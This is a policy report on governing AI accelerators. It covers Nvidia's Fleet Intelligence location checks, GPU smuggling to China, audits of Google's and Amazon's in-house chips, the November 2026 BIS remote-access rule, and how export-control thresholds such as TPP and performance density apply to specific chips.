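Nvidia says Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 data-center GPUs. For comparison, 100,000 is about 1.4 percent of the 7 million Hopper and Blackwell chips the company had shipped outside China by October 2025, and a smaller share of the total today. The 100,000 figure is also less than a quarter of the 450,000 chips in the smuggling estimate that Tavenner cites.

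Most of these GPUs probably belong to companies that signed up for help with maintenance. Lambda and IREN, two cloud providers, tested the software before its general release, and Lambda's chief scientific officer praised its warnings of hardware failures. Customers like these help find bugs, but their experience is little evidence of how the tool performs against an operator who wants to falsify its results.

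The new requirement should raise the number, but it is hard to tell by how much. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) points out that Nvidia gave no start date and didn't say which chip generations the requirement covers or what will happen to companies that refuse. Nvidia also didn't say whether BIS will receive any data outside audits. The obvious penalty would be to stop selling to a company that refuses, which Nvidia could do without any new legal power. But that would only affect future purchases, so it may not deter a smuggler who already has the chips.

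The requirement also depends on the customer's type of business. A manufacturer or university that buys GPUs for its own use isn't a neocloud, and neither is a reseller that never turns the machines on. If Nvidia enforces the rule strictly against neoclouds, smugglers will have a reason to buy through other kinds of companies.

### The diversion it is meant to stop

Huang no longer disputes that smuggling happens. Gioino (2026) reports in *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* that, after 11 hours of questioning in Congress, Huang admitted some Nvidia chips had ended up in China but maintained that Nvidia hadn't known. Huang told the Senate much the same on December 3.

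Criminal cases account for only a small part of the estimated total. By December 2025 the Justice Department had brought cases against smuggling rings that had allegedly tried to send more than $160 million in Nvidia chips to China. At roughly $30,000 a chip, that is about 5,300 chips, or around 1 percent of the 450,000 in the estimate. The share may have risen in the year since, but most of the estimated total has never come before a court. Better location data would help check the estimate as well as catch smugglers.

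The case that dominated the hearings involves much larger sums. Radar Digital's *Jensen Huang testifies in Congress and Nvidia strengthens chip controls* reports that documents show $13.3 billion in contracts involving Megaspeed, a Singapore company. That figure is the value of the contracts, not of chips traced to China, and Huang testified that he believed Megaspeed had not diverted any. Nvidia still stopped selling to the company in June 2025 after inspecting its data centers. Huang said the inspectors got the impression that Megaspeed didn't want them to look at some of the boxes.

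Fleet Intelligence could have helped in a situation like that. If Megaspeed had been required to register every GPU, each chip in those boxes would either have reported to Nvidia or been missing from the list. Inspectors could then have pursued a specific discrepancy instead of relying on an impression.

A location check would have been less help with the other problem senators raised, the remote use of chips. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) records the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, describing reports that Chinese developers were remotely using advanced American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. Those chips would pass a location check because they are where they are supposed to be.

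The $160 million in prosecutions and the Megaspeed investigation both concern Nvidia chips. That supports starting with Nvidia, but it doesn't show that smugglers avoid other vendors. AMD supplied about 8 percent of the computing capacity that it and Nvidia shipped between 2022 and 2025. If smugglers chose between the two in proportion to supply, and each case involved chips from only one vendor, there would be about a 43 percent chance (0.92<sup>10</sup>) that ten cases included no AMD chips. Smugglers probably do prefer Nvidia, since developers write most AI software for its chips first. Location checks on Nvidia chips alone would weaken that preference.

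### What the other vendors have

To check locations as Nvidia does, another vendor would need signed replies, servers in known places to time them, and a reason for customers to take part, in addition to a tool that warns of overheating.

Intel already runs an attestation service, Trust Authority, that can check signed evidence from a server containing both an Intel processor and an Nvidia GPU. It verifies the processor's evidence itself and forwards the GPU's evidence to Nvidia's service. This process doesn't involve location, but it shows that two vendors' systems can work together and how closely attestation is tied to the company that made the chip.

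Running that service doesn't commit Intel to checking where its own chips are. Intel and AMD both belong to the Semiconductor Industry Association, one of the trade groups that asked for a feasibility review before any legislation. Nvidia, also a member, has now partly answered the feasibility question by putting its own location checks into use.

### Whether going first helps

The best argument for having one vendor go first is that it replaces speculation with a working product. Before Fleet Intelligence, a vendor could say that nobody knew whether data centers would tolerate this kind of monitoring or how much it would slow their machines. Nvidia can now point to more than 100,000 GPUs and an agent that should use less than 1 percent of a server's processor time. A legislator drafting a wider rule can ask AMD why it couldn't do something similar. AMD could fairly reply that a list of cooperative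 customers doesn't prove the location check is secure, but it would find it harder to argue that the basic system is impractical.

Nvidia also gives customers a reason to install the software by warning them about failing hardware in return for their data, which includes location. Any large vendor could do the same, and this would probably meet less resistance than a tool designed only for enforcement.

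Engineering cost is a weak objection in Nvidia's case, because a company of its size can afford a monitoring service, especially one built largely from tools it already had. The loss of trust could do more damage. In December 2025 Nvidia told customers that the service was optional, and less than a year later it was compulsory for some of them. Foreign buyers who suspected in 2025 that monitoring would become mandatory were right, and they may now trust Nvidia's other assurances less, even though the company hasn't broken its promise about kill switches and the software still can't control a chip.

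The data is also commercially sensitive. Nvidia runs its own cloud service, DGX Cloud, so some neoclouds could be giving a potential competitor a detailed record of how busy their machines are. A regulator interested in smuggling needs to know which chips are where, but has little use for their temperature or utilization. Nvidia could ease neoclouds' concern by letting companies meet the requirement with identity and location data alone. According to Nvidia's code documentation (Nvidia, 2026), the agent can already send telemetry to other compatible systems, so a version that reports directly to an auditor seems feasible.

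Going first also makes it harder for a vendor to deny knowing about smuggling. Huang's defense in Congress was that Nvidia hadn't known about the smuggling, which becomes much harder to sustain if its servers record replies that could only have come from China. A competitor that doesn't collect location data avoids this problem, so it has a legal reason as well as a commercial one to wait.

There is little evidence yet on whether customers will leave. The requirement was announced only days before the Senate hearing, and sales figures will take months to show any effect. One early reaction suggests that buyers will accept the requirement if they have to. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, which sells Nvidia systems in Malaysia, complained to Martin that the government's new export rules were slowing business with honest customers. But he said his company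 would gladly adopt Fleet Intelligence if that helped it get approval for GPUs. Chips are so scarce that getting them matters more to him than being monitored. Buyers might be less willing to accept monitoring from a vendor whose chips are in less demand.

Nvidia's decision is also poor evidence that vendors will act without pressure. It came a week after the board reinstated Huang, when two congressional hearings were days away and the Chip Security Act was pending. AMD and Intel didn't face the same scrutiny. Nvidia may have introduced the requirement as much because of the threat of a law as out of its own interests. If so, other vendors would be less likely to follow if that threat were removed.

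Nvidia has accepted the burden of location checks, so it has a reason to want its competitors to share it. So far it has asked Congress to put the remote-access rules into law, but on smuggling it has offered only to work with Congress and the administration. It could still argue that its own program makes mandatory location checks unnecessary.

A mandate could also keep BIS from having to rely on Nvidia's own checks. Nvidia runs the servers that check the chips and keeps the records, but it has a financial interest in the result because it sells the chips. More voluntary adoption would not fix this, because if AMD and Intel copied Nvidia's arrangement, each company would be vouching for its own sales. At the hearing, Senator Elizabeth Warren accused Huang of misleading the public by saying that Nvidia had found no evidence of diversion, and he insisted that he had said what he believed.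 An independent record of where the chips were would have made that dispute easier to settle.

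## Accelerators that cloud companies build for themselves

The main in-house accelerators are Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium, Microsoft's Maia and Meta's MTIA. TPUs and Trainium alone make up about a quarter of the world's AI computing capacity. While a chip stays in its designer's data centers, the designer's own government can learn most of what it needs by auditing the company, without any new feature on the chip. Audits work much less well when a rival government has to trust the result or when someone else owns the chip. In 2026 Google began delivering TPUs to customers' data centers, so regulators can no longer assume that these chips stay with the companies that designed them.

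### What an auditor could already inspect

Amazon doesn't sell its Trainium chips through resellers, so they are less likely than Nvidia's GPUs to go missing. It also has reason to track each chip, because it has to repair the chips, bill customers for using them and record their value in its accounts. Its largest sites, such as the one it runs for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, are very hard to hide.

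Google and Amazon also have their own security hardware. Google fits its servers with a security chip called Titan, which checks the signature on a server's startup firmware before the main processor can run it. Each Titan chip uses a unique secret key to prove its server's identity to Google's network. Amazon's Nitro system moves networking, storage and management onto separate cards, and a Nitro security chip protects the server's firmware from changes. Amazon designed Nitro so that its own staff can't log in to a customer's server or read its memory.

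Google's Titan and Amazon's Nitro already work as roots of trust, so the two companies would have less to build than a startup if a regulator required attestation. But these systems mainly identify servers, so an auditor would still have to check that the accelerators inside match the inventory. Neither system provides a meter that outsiders can check. The companies also control the keys and the systems that verify them, so a signed inventory is useful for detecting theft or a technician's carelessness but is weak evidence that the company itself is reporting honestly.

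Auditors can make up for some of this by visiting data centers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes inspectors counting the chips at a site and installing cameras to make sure none leave. Governments could start these inspections immediately if they had access, whereas new on-chip features would take years.

The same paper describes "compute accounting", a way to check what the chips are doing. The operator keeps a register of each chip's work, and a verifier tests samples of it, for instance by rerunning parts of the declared jobs. The operator must then show that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a forbidden training run.

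The larger the site and the longer the run, the more complete the register must be. New Carlisle could do about 1.1 × 10<sup>27</sup> operations in 90 days, so a run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations would use about 9 percent of its chip-hours in that period. To rule out such a run, an auditor would have to account for at least 91 percent of them. If the developer spread the run over a year, it would use only about 2 percent of the site's chip-hours, and the auditor would have to account for about 98 percent.

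Amazon's billing records would probably assign almost every hour at its New Carlisle data center to Anthropic, without showing whether Anthropic was training a model or serving customers. Nitro keeps Amazon from looking inside its customers' machines, so an auditor would need Anthropic's records too. Google DeepMind is a simpler case because Google both owns the chips and trains the models.

Vetting the operator is also familiar to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). Its *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) let the agency approve data centers in certain countries in advance, so exporters didn't need a separate license for each shipment. Companies in the program had to accept on-site reviews by US officials.

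### TPUs in other companies' buildings

At the end of 2025, outside sales of TPUs were still mostly a prospect. Fortune (2025) quoted an analyst who thought it unclear how focused Google was on selling the chips to third parties. By July 2026, Alphabet's finance chief, Anat Ashkenazi, had told investors that Google started delivering TPU systems to customers' data centers in the second quarter, according to Constellation Research's *Google Cloud starts shipping TPU systems, becomes chipmaker*. In October, the head of Google Cloud, Thomas Kurian, called these sales "a meaningful contributor" to growth in a quarter when the unit's revenue doubled to $30.7 billion, as Haranas (2026) reports in *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU ‘Extraordinary Demand’*.

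According to IEEE ComSoc, customers can now rent TPUs in Google's cloud, buy whole systems for their own data centers (as Anthropic has done), or get access through a cloud joint venture between Google and the investment firm Blackstone. Buyers also get networking, storage, system software and compilers (the programs that translate a developer's code into instructions for the chip).

These terms don't specify who manages the machines after delivery. If Google manages them, it can keep them in its own inventory and notice when one disappears. If the buyer manages them, Google's records may be no better than Nvidia's for a GPU it has sold.

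The number of TPUs outside Google's buildings is probably still small, but it should grow quickly. Ashkenazi expected "the vast majority" of the revenue from existing agreements to come in 2027. Morgan Stanley estimated in August 2026 that Google could sell $84 billion of TPUs in 2027, not counting cloud rentals, according to IEEE ComSoc. The bank had earlier assumed $13 billion for every 500,000 chips, or $26,000 each. At that price, $84 billion would buy about 3.2 million TPUs. Newer chips sold as complete systems probably cost more, so the number could be far lower. But even a million would exceed the roughly 800,000 TPUs that shipped for all purposes in the third quarter of 2026.

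Amazon has gone less far than Google. It rents out Trainium through its cloud, and in December 2025 it announced "AI Factories", in which it installs Trainium or Nvidia servers in a customer's data center. Amazon keeps operating the servers, so its records should remain useful. Microsoft built Maia for its Azure cloud, and Meta built MTIA for its own services, especially for ranking posts and advertisements. There is no sign that either company sells its chips on anything like Google's scale.

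An exemption for in-house chips should depend on who owns and runs each chip. If a regulator instead exempted all TPUs, the exemption would also cover those that a customer could resell or ship to another country.

That is a problem for any feature that has to be built into the silicon. Google sells the same kinds of chip that it uses, and when it designs a chip it may not know which copies it will sell. The simplest solution would be to put the feature in every TPU and let Google leave it switched off in its own data centers. Google would have to do some extra engineering on chips that don't need the feature, but adding it to a chip after a sale would be much harder.

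### The November 2026 rule on remote access

While Congress debated features on chips, the US government began regulating the companies that rent them out. BIS had said in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing power through the cloud wasn't an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

This left a large gap. BIS confirmed in guidance that exporters needed a license to supply advanced chips to a company headquartered in China, even if the chips were going to a third country (Crowell & Moring, *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau*, 2026). But the same company could rent the chips from a data center in Malaysia. BIS had begun to narrow the gap in January 2026 with a rule that made customer checks to prevent unauthorized remote access a condition of some licenses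 (Federal Register, 2026).

The November rule goes much further. The agency's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes the aim as bringing remote access into line with the existing controls on shipments. The most detailed account is Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). BIS filed the rule on November 16, and it took effect on November 19. It is an "interim final" rule, which means that it applies while the public comments on it. The comment period runs until January 19, 2027, and the terms could still change.

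A supplier now needs a license to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips if it knows they will go into a data center that provides "significant" computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Data centers that were already serving such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license. The rule exempts commercial recommendation systems, such as those that online shops use.

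"Significant" means that the chips' combined total processing performance (TPP) is more than 12 million. A chip's TPP is its speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it is working on. An H100 does about 1,000 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 16,000. The threshold is therefore about 750 H100s, 1,100 Trainium2s or 330 TPU v7s.

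That limit is low for frontier training. At 30 percent of peak speed, 750 H100s would do about 1.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations in 90 days, less than half a percent of what it took to train Grok 4. To match that run in the same time, a Chinese developer would have to rent just under the limit at about 285 separate data centers and make them work together. The rule adds up the capacity of "linked" sites that share resources and balance work between them, so it would probably apply to such a plan, but BIS would have to find out about it.

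The rule defines the products it covers by their export classification and names no chipmaker, as EconoTimes' *U.S. Extends Advanced Computing Controls to Data Centers Worldwide* (2026) points out. A data center in Malaysia that rents TPUs to a Chinese company faces the same threshold as one that rents Nvidia GPUs, even if Google owns the data center. The rule also covers a later change of use, so an operator can't install chips for local customers and then switch them to Chinese customers without a license.

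The export rule probably does little about data centers in the United States. Export rules apply to shipments abroad and to transfers within foreign countries, and BIS describes this one as aimed at data centers in third countries. Trainium chips that Amazon installs in Indiana stay in the country no matter who rents them. A bill that would extend export controls to remote access has passed the House, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026).

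Another part of the rule comes close to accepting an operator's records in place of a license. Suppliers now need a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS considers diversion more likely than in most countries. Stan (2026) explains in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that shipments to companies headquartered in the United States are exempt as long as someone files monthly reports.

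Amazon can send Trainium chips to its own data center in Singapore without a license if it reports them, while a Singaporean neocloud needs a license for its Nvidia GPUs. According to Morrison Foerster, the company that ships or transfers the chips does the reporting. Google would therefore send the chips, receive them and write the report when it moves TPUs between its own sites. The Chip Security Act's option of company attestations would require a similar degree of trust in the company.

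### What the operator knows and the chip doesn't

A rule on operators can work quickly. This one took effect three days after BIS filed it and didn't require vendors to redesign anything. It applies to chips sold years ago as well as to new ones.

Operators can also investigate who their customers are. For controlling remote access, this is much more useful than a location feature, which can't identify customers. According to Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, the rule requires data centers, foundries and exporters to investigate their customers, including any indirect ownership from the listed countries.

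But the checks work only if the operator wants to find the answer. Suppliers need a license only if they have "knowledge" of the forbidden use, and a customer can hide its identity by using a company registered in Singapore. An operator that makes most of its money from Chinese customers has little reason to look closely. BIS could inspect its contracts and payments, but only after deciding the operator was worth investigating.

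A rule about customers also doesn't control which models run on the chips. Feldgoise, Dohmen and Bresnick (2026) found in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* that at least 16 providers based outside China, including Amazon, were offering the latest model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. None of these providers is Chinese, so the rule doesn't stop them from renting the chips. On-chip metering wouldn't help either, because a count of operations is much the same whichever country a model comes from.

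### When an audit can replace a chip feature

Audits are enough to deal with smuggling as long as in-house chips stay with their owners. Amazon would gain very little from smuggling its own Trainium chips, and it would risk a business worth far more. Inspectors could compare its purchases from the factory with its inventory and visit a sample of sites. A location check would add little. TPUs that Google has sold need the same checks as Nvidia's GPUs, especially if the first buyer passes them on.

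A domestic limit on training is harder to audit, because the chips' owner is now the company with a reason to hide violations. Techzine's *Google prioritizes AGI over cloud customers* reports that when investors asked how Google divides its TPUs, chief executive Sundar Pichai said that the work needed to stay at the frontier of AI comes first and that other products and cloud customers share the rest. A limit on training would restrict the use of TPUs that Google values most, and Google would keep the records needed to audit it.

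A meter on the chip would give outsiders less assurance about Google's TPUs than about Nvidia's GPUs. If an Nvidia customer lies about its GPUs, Nvidia's signed data might expose the lie, since Nvidia is a separate company. Google designs the TPU, signs its firmware and owns the building, so if Google also built the meter, outsiders would still be relying on Google to report on itself. The meter would add real assurance only if outsiders could examine the design and confirm that the chips in use matched it.

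Even without meters, the US government can check an American company by demanding job logs and electricity records, questioning engineers under oath and prosecuting anyone who lies. A secret training run on hundreds of thousands of chips would also involve many employees, any of whom could report it. The government can therefore probably use audits to enforce a domestic limit on the few companies that own large fleets of in-house chips. Meters would make the checks cheaper and more continuous, but the government could start enforcing the limit before they are in place.

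None of this would reassure China if the US and China agreed to limit training. The US government might be helping Amazon hide a training run, so an American audit of Amazon would prove little to China. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* argues that physical access can often substitute for technology that doesn't exist yet. Here that would mean letting Chinese inspectors into Amazon's New Carlisle data center.

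Inspectors could count chips there without learning much that was secret, but checking what the chips had done would be far more intrusive. To rerun a sample of Anthropic's jobs, inspectors would need its code and data, and a data center that both governments trusted not to leak them. On-chip meters could reduce how much inspectors had to see, but inspectors would still have to visit to check that nobody had tampered with the meters or installed other chips beside them.

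Inspections also become impractical if training is spread across many sites. According to the paper, sites with as few as 5,000 chips might be combined for a large training run. Matching Grok 4 in 90 days would take about 43 sites with 5,000 H100s each, and to rule out such a run, each government would have to let inspectors into every site of that size. An agreement could rely on inspectors for in-house chips if it covered only the largest data centers, but covering smaller sites too would require features on the chips themselves, including TPUs and Trainium.

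Auditors can't switch a chip off either. This hardly matters while Amazon owns the hardware, because a court can order Amazon to stop a training run and Amazon can cut the power. It would matter for TPUs in a foreign customer's data center if the customer's government told the customer to ignore such an order. The only way to stop those chips remotely would be to make them require a valid license to keep running, and Google would have to build that in before it sold them.

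## Export-control definitions and the vendors they reach

BIS can regulate Google's and Amazon's chips without naming either company, because US export controls define an AI chip by its performance. Nearly every accelerator now sold for data centers meets the definition. A law that required governance features could use the same definition, as the Chip Security Act does. But export controls impose no duties on a company whose chips stay in the United States, even if those chips meet the definition.

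### How the definition works

BIS gives each type of controlled product an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). ECCN 3A090 covers advanced AI chips, and 4A090 covers the computers and circuit boards that contain them. The text of 3A090 is in the eCFR, the US government's continuously updated edition of federal regulations. Whether a chip falls under 3A090 depends on two numbers and the market the chip is for.

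The main number is total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's peak rate of multiply-accumulate steps, in trillions a second. Each step multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. The formula includes a 2 because each step counts as two operations, as it does on data sheets. The bit length is that of the longer number being multiplied. A chip has a TPP of 4,800 if it does 600 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers or 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers.

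Many chips run twice as fast when the numbers are half as long, so their TPP is the same in either format. If TPP differs between formats, the highest value counts. The exporter must use the chip's "dense" speed, which leaves out any gain from skipping zeros. Vendors often advertise the "sparse" speed, which can be twice as high.

The other number is performance density, which is TPP divided by the area, in square millimeters, of the chip's logic dies (the pieces of silicon that do the computing). Only dies made with modern, non-planar transistors count toward the area, so a vendor can't lower the density by adding cheap silicon from an old process. A chip falls under 3A090 if it meets any row of this table.

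| Paragraph | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | Any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to under 5.92 |

The rows are simpler for a single-die chip, because standard lithography machines can't print a die larger than about 858 square millimeters. At that size, a TPP of 2,400 gives a density of 2.8, above the required 1.6. So 3A090 covers every single-die data-center chip with a TPP of at least 2,400 and none with a TPP below 1,600. Between those figures, it covers a chip only if its density is at least 3.2.

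These rules apply in full to chips that are either designed or marketed for data centers. A gaming chip falls under 3A090 only if its TPP is 4,800 or more, and even then the exporter can often use a license exception instead of applying for a license. The rules do not exempt chips that a company makes for itself. BIS's list of examples includes TPUs and application-specific integrated circuits, which include most in-house accelerators.

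A mandate that cited only 3A090 and 4A090 could miss chips and servers with encryption functions, which can fall under separate encryption codes. Governance features rely heavily on encryption. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed this gap in its own rules by adding ".z" paragraphs to nine other ECCNs, and a mandate would need to include those paragraphs too. *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (BIS, June 2026) confirmed that BIS's guidance on Chinese-owned buyers also applied to them.

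### What BIS has changed since 2022

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began the chip controls with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), which covered a chip only if it reached the equivalent of 4,800 TPP and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) replaced those criteria with paragraphs .a and .b. The thresholds for processors have stayed the same since then, although BIS has repeatedly changed the rules around them.

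The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added high-bandwidth memory to entry 3A090 as paragraph .c in December 2024, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*. In January 2025, BIS expanded the license requirement for 3A090.a chips worldwide through the AI Diffusion Rule. It issued another rule that month directing foundries to presume that some advanced chips fall under 3A090.a, and it corrected the entry's license requirement in February.

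Four more changes followed in 2026:

- In January, BIS eased its policy on licenses for some chips going to China.
- In April, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) gave chip designers until December 31 to apply for approved status, which affects how foundries treat their chips.
- In July, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) amended the rules for the United Arab Emirates.
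- In November, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally withdrew the worldwide license requirement, along with adding the limits on renting chips to Chinese companies.

Morrison Foerster's summary of the November rule lists no change to the performance thresholds. After the rule, suppliers need a license to send 3A090.a chips to three groups of countries, which include China, Russia and much of the Middle East. They also need one for the five countries where BIS sees a high risk of diversion, but generally not for Germany or Japan.

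### Eight accelerators against the thresholds

The table below applies the formula to the peak speeds that manufacturers publish, with TPP rounded.

| Chip | Peak speed (trillion operations a second) | Bit length | TPP | Paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 1,979 | 8 | 15,800 | 3A090.a |
| AMD MI325X | 1,307 | 16 | 20,900 | 3A090.a |
| Intel Gaudi 3 | 1,835 | 16 | 29,400 | 3A090.a |
| Google TPU v5e | 197 | 16 | 3,150 | 3A090.a or .b |
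| Google TPU v7 | 4,614 | 8 | 36,900 | 3A090.a |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 667 | 16 | 10,700 | 3A090.a |
| Cerebras WSE-3 | 125,000 | 16 | 2,000,000 | 3A090.a |
| Groq LPU (first generation) | 750 | 8 | 6,000 | 3A090.a |

All eight fall under 3A090, most by a wide margin. The TPU v5e, a low-cost chip that Google introduced in 2023, is the only one with a TPP below 4,800. Google doesn't publish its die area. If the die is smaller than about 530 square millimeters, the density is above 5.92 and the chip falls under paragraph .a. A larger die would put it under paragraph .b.

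Groq is a startup that designs chips for inference. Its LPU does 188 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, for a TPP of about 3,000, but its 8-bit speed raises its TPP to 6,000. A vendor could move such a chip from paragraph .a to .b by disabling the 8-bit mode.

A mandate that used these thresholds would apply equally to Nvidia, AMD, Intel, Google and Amazon, and would cover a startup once it made a competitive chip.

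### Chips that strain the definition

The Cerebras chip is a whole wafer with an area of 46,225 square millimeters. Its advertised speed may include the benefit of skipping zeros, which the TPP formula excludes. Even if the dense speed were only a tenth of the advertised one, the TPP would be 200,000, about 40 times the 4,800 threshold. Its density would then be 4.3, below both the H100's 19 and the 5.92 line, but a chip with a TPP above 4,800 falls under 3A090.a at any density. Wafers would mainly be a problem for a rule that counted chips, because even on the low estimate one wafer has the TPP of about 13 H100s.

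Vendors now build many accelerators from several smaller dies, or chiplets, in one package. The TPP formula adds up all the processing units on an integrated circuit, so splitting a processor into chiplets inside one package doesn't lower the total. Nvidia's B200, which joins two large dies, has a TPP of about 36,000.

A vendor could instead sell the pieces as separate small chips, but the density test makes this harder. A 100-square-millimeter chip as dense as the H100 would have a TPP of only about 1,900, but 3A090.a would still cover it because of its density. To avoid that, the vendor would have to shrink the chip to about 80 square millimeters, which brings its TPP below 1,600. Ten of those would roughly equal an H100, and 4A090 wouldn't cover a server full of them because it applies only to servers that contain a controlled chip. The definition doesn't prevent this, but the extra connections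 would waste a lot of power and money, so it is probably a weak threat to a limit on training.

#### Memory bandwidth

TPP leaves out how fast a chip can read its memory, which often matters more than arithmetic for inference. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the chip has to read the model's weights, the numbers learned in training. If the weights take up 70 gigabytes, an H100, which reads 3,350 gigabytes a second, can produce at most about 48 tokens a second for one user. Nvidia's H20, made for China, reads 4,000 gigabytes a second and could produce up to about 57. Yet the H20's TPP is 2,368, less than a sixth of the H100's and too low for 3A090.

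When a chip serves many users at once, it can use each weight for several of them after reading it, so arithmetic speed matters again and the H20's advantage shrinks or disappears. Still, a chip that counts as minor under BIS's definition can be excellent for some of today's most important work, including generating the attempts that models learn from in training.

The thresholds for processors still leave out memory, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) considers it in other rules. Paragraph .c covers high-bandwidth memory that isn't packaged with a processor, and in 2025 the government began requiring a license to send some chips to China because of their memory speed. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (BIS, 2026) allows case-by-case review of exports to China if a chip's TPP is below 21,000 and its total bandwidth for DRAM (ordinary working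 memory, including high-bandwidth memory) is below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Chips that miss either limit still face a presumption of denial.

The bandwidth limit suits Nvidia's and AMD's designs but can be a poor measure of another vendor's. Groq's first chip has no DRAM. It holds the model's weights in memory on the die, which it can read at up to 80,000 gigabytes a second, about 17 times the H200's rate. None of that counts as DRAM bandwidth, so the chip is well inside both limits. This isn't an easy way around the rule, because the on-die memory holds only 230 megabytes and a 70-gigabyte model would need more than 300 chips.

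#### CPUs with AI functions

General-purpose processors (CPUs) create the opposite problem, because the definition covers some that BIS probably didn't mean to control. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, analyzed more than 900 AI chip products and found that three of Tachyum's Prodigy CPUs and Tesla's D1 chip might need a full license for export to China. Thirteen of Intel's Xeon data-center CPUs appeared eligible for the exception that requires only advance notice to BIS. CSET infers that BIS didn't intend to cover CPUs, because it left them off its list of examples for 3A090 but included them in the list for a weaker control that it updated at the same time.

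CPU makers rarely publish a figure for trillions of operations a second, so an exporter has to work it out from the number of cores, the operations each core does in a clock cycle, and the clock speed. Take Intel's Xeon Platinum 8592+, which has 64 cores that can each do 2,048 8-bit operations a cycle. With all cores running at their boosted speed of 2.9 gigahertz:

64 × 2,048 × 2.9 billion ≈ 380 trillion operations a second

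That gives a TPP of about 3,040. The processor has roughly 1,530 square millimeters of silicon, so its density is about 2.0 and it falls under 3A090.b. At its base speed of 1.9 gigahertz, its TPP is about 1,990 and its density 1.3, so it falls outside the definition.

CSET used the boosted speed where it could, but noted that BIS had given no guidance on which speed to use, though BIS's requirement to use the theoretical maximum favors CSET's choice. Under a mandate for governance features, the choice of speed would determine whether Intel had to build location checks or meters into processors that companies buy to run websites and databases. Congress could exempt CPUs, but some cloud providers already use them for inference, and the exemption would matter more as CPUs got better at AI.

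### Products built to stay under the line

Nvidia has repeatedly redesigned its chips for China to fit the rules. The 2022 rule covered only chips with both high processing performance and fast connections, so Nvidia kept the performance and slowed the connections. The A800 was an A100 with its link speed cut from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second, and the H800 was an H100 cut from 900 to 400. The Chinese developer DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, so the slower links didn't stop Chinese companies from training strong models.

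BIS responded in 2023 by dropping the link-speed condition and adding performance density, which a legal summary on Mondaq describes as a new regulatory parameter. Nvidia then produced another set of chips that fell outside the new definition.

| Product | TPP | Density | How it avoided the definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| A800 | 4,992 | 6.0 | Links slower than 600 GB/s (2022 rule) |
| H800 | 15,800 | 19 | Links slower than 600 GB/s (2022 rule) |
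| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | TPP below 2,400 and density below 3.2 |
| L20 | 1,912 | 3.1 | TPP below 2,400 and density below 3.2 |
| L2 | 1,544 | 5.2 | TPP below 1,600 |
| GeForce RTX 4090 D | 4,708 | 7.7 | TPP below 4,800 and sold for gaming |

The H20 is 32 points below the 2,400 threshold. It uses the H100's full-size die with most of the arithmetic units disabled, and the unused area helps keep it under the limits by lowering its performance density. The RTX 4090 D would fall under 3A090.a if it were sold for data centers. Like Nvidia, Intel made special versions of its chips for China, including the Gaudi 2, Gaudi 3 and Data Center GPU Max, according to CSET.

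If Congress required governance features only above these thresholds, vendors could sell chips just below them without the features. This gap would be tolerable for a limit on training. A run the size of Grok 4's would take about 214,000 H100s or about 1.4 million H20s for 90 days, and anyone buying that many H20s would be hard to miss. The gap matters more for inference, where the H20's performance falls much less short of the H100's.

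A regulator can discourage redesigns by restricting chips that technically comply. The Mondaq summary describes a "gray zone" in the 2023 rules for chips that stay under the thresholds but defeat the rules' purpose. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that the H20, and any chip that matched its memory or connection speeds, needed a license for export to China. This discretion closes loopholes quickly, but a vendor planning a chip three years ahead can't design for a rule that doesn't exist yet. Building in a meter is a much larger commitment than disabling some cores, so vendors would have more reason to object.

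In January 2026 BIS set the limit for case-by-case review to fit existing products. AMD's MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900, just under the limit of 21,000, and BIS named that chip and Nvidia's H200 as examples of what the policy covers.

### Meeting the definition without owing anything

The January 2026 rule cites the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the law behind BIS's chip controls. The act lets BIS regulate exports, re-exports from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country. A chip's speed does not change the scope of that power. Amazon therefore needs no license to install Trainium2 chips in Indiana, even though each has more than twice the TPP needed for 3A090.a. Google likewise needs no license to sell a TPU to a customer in Texas.

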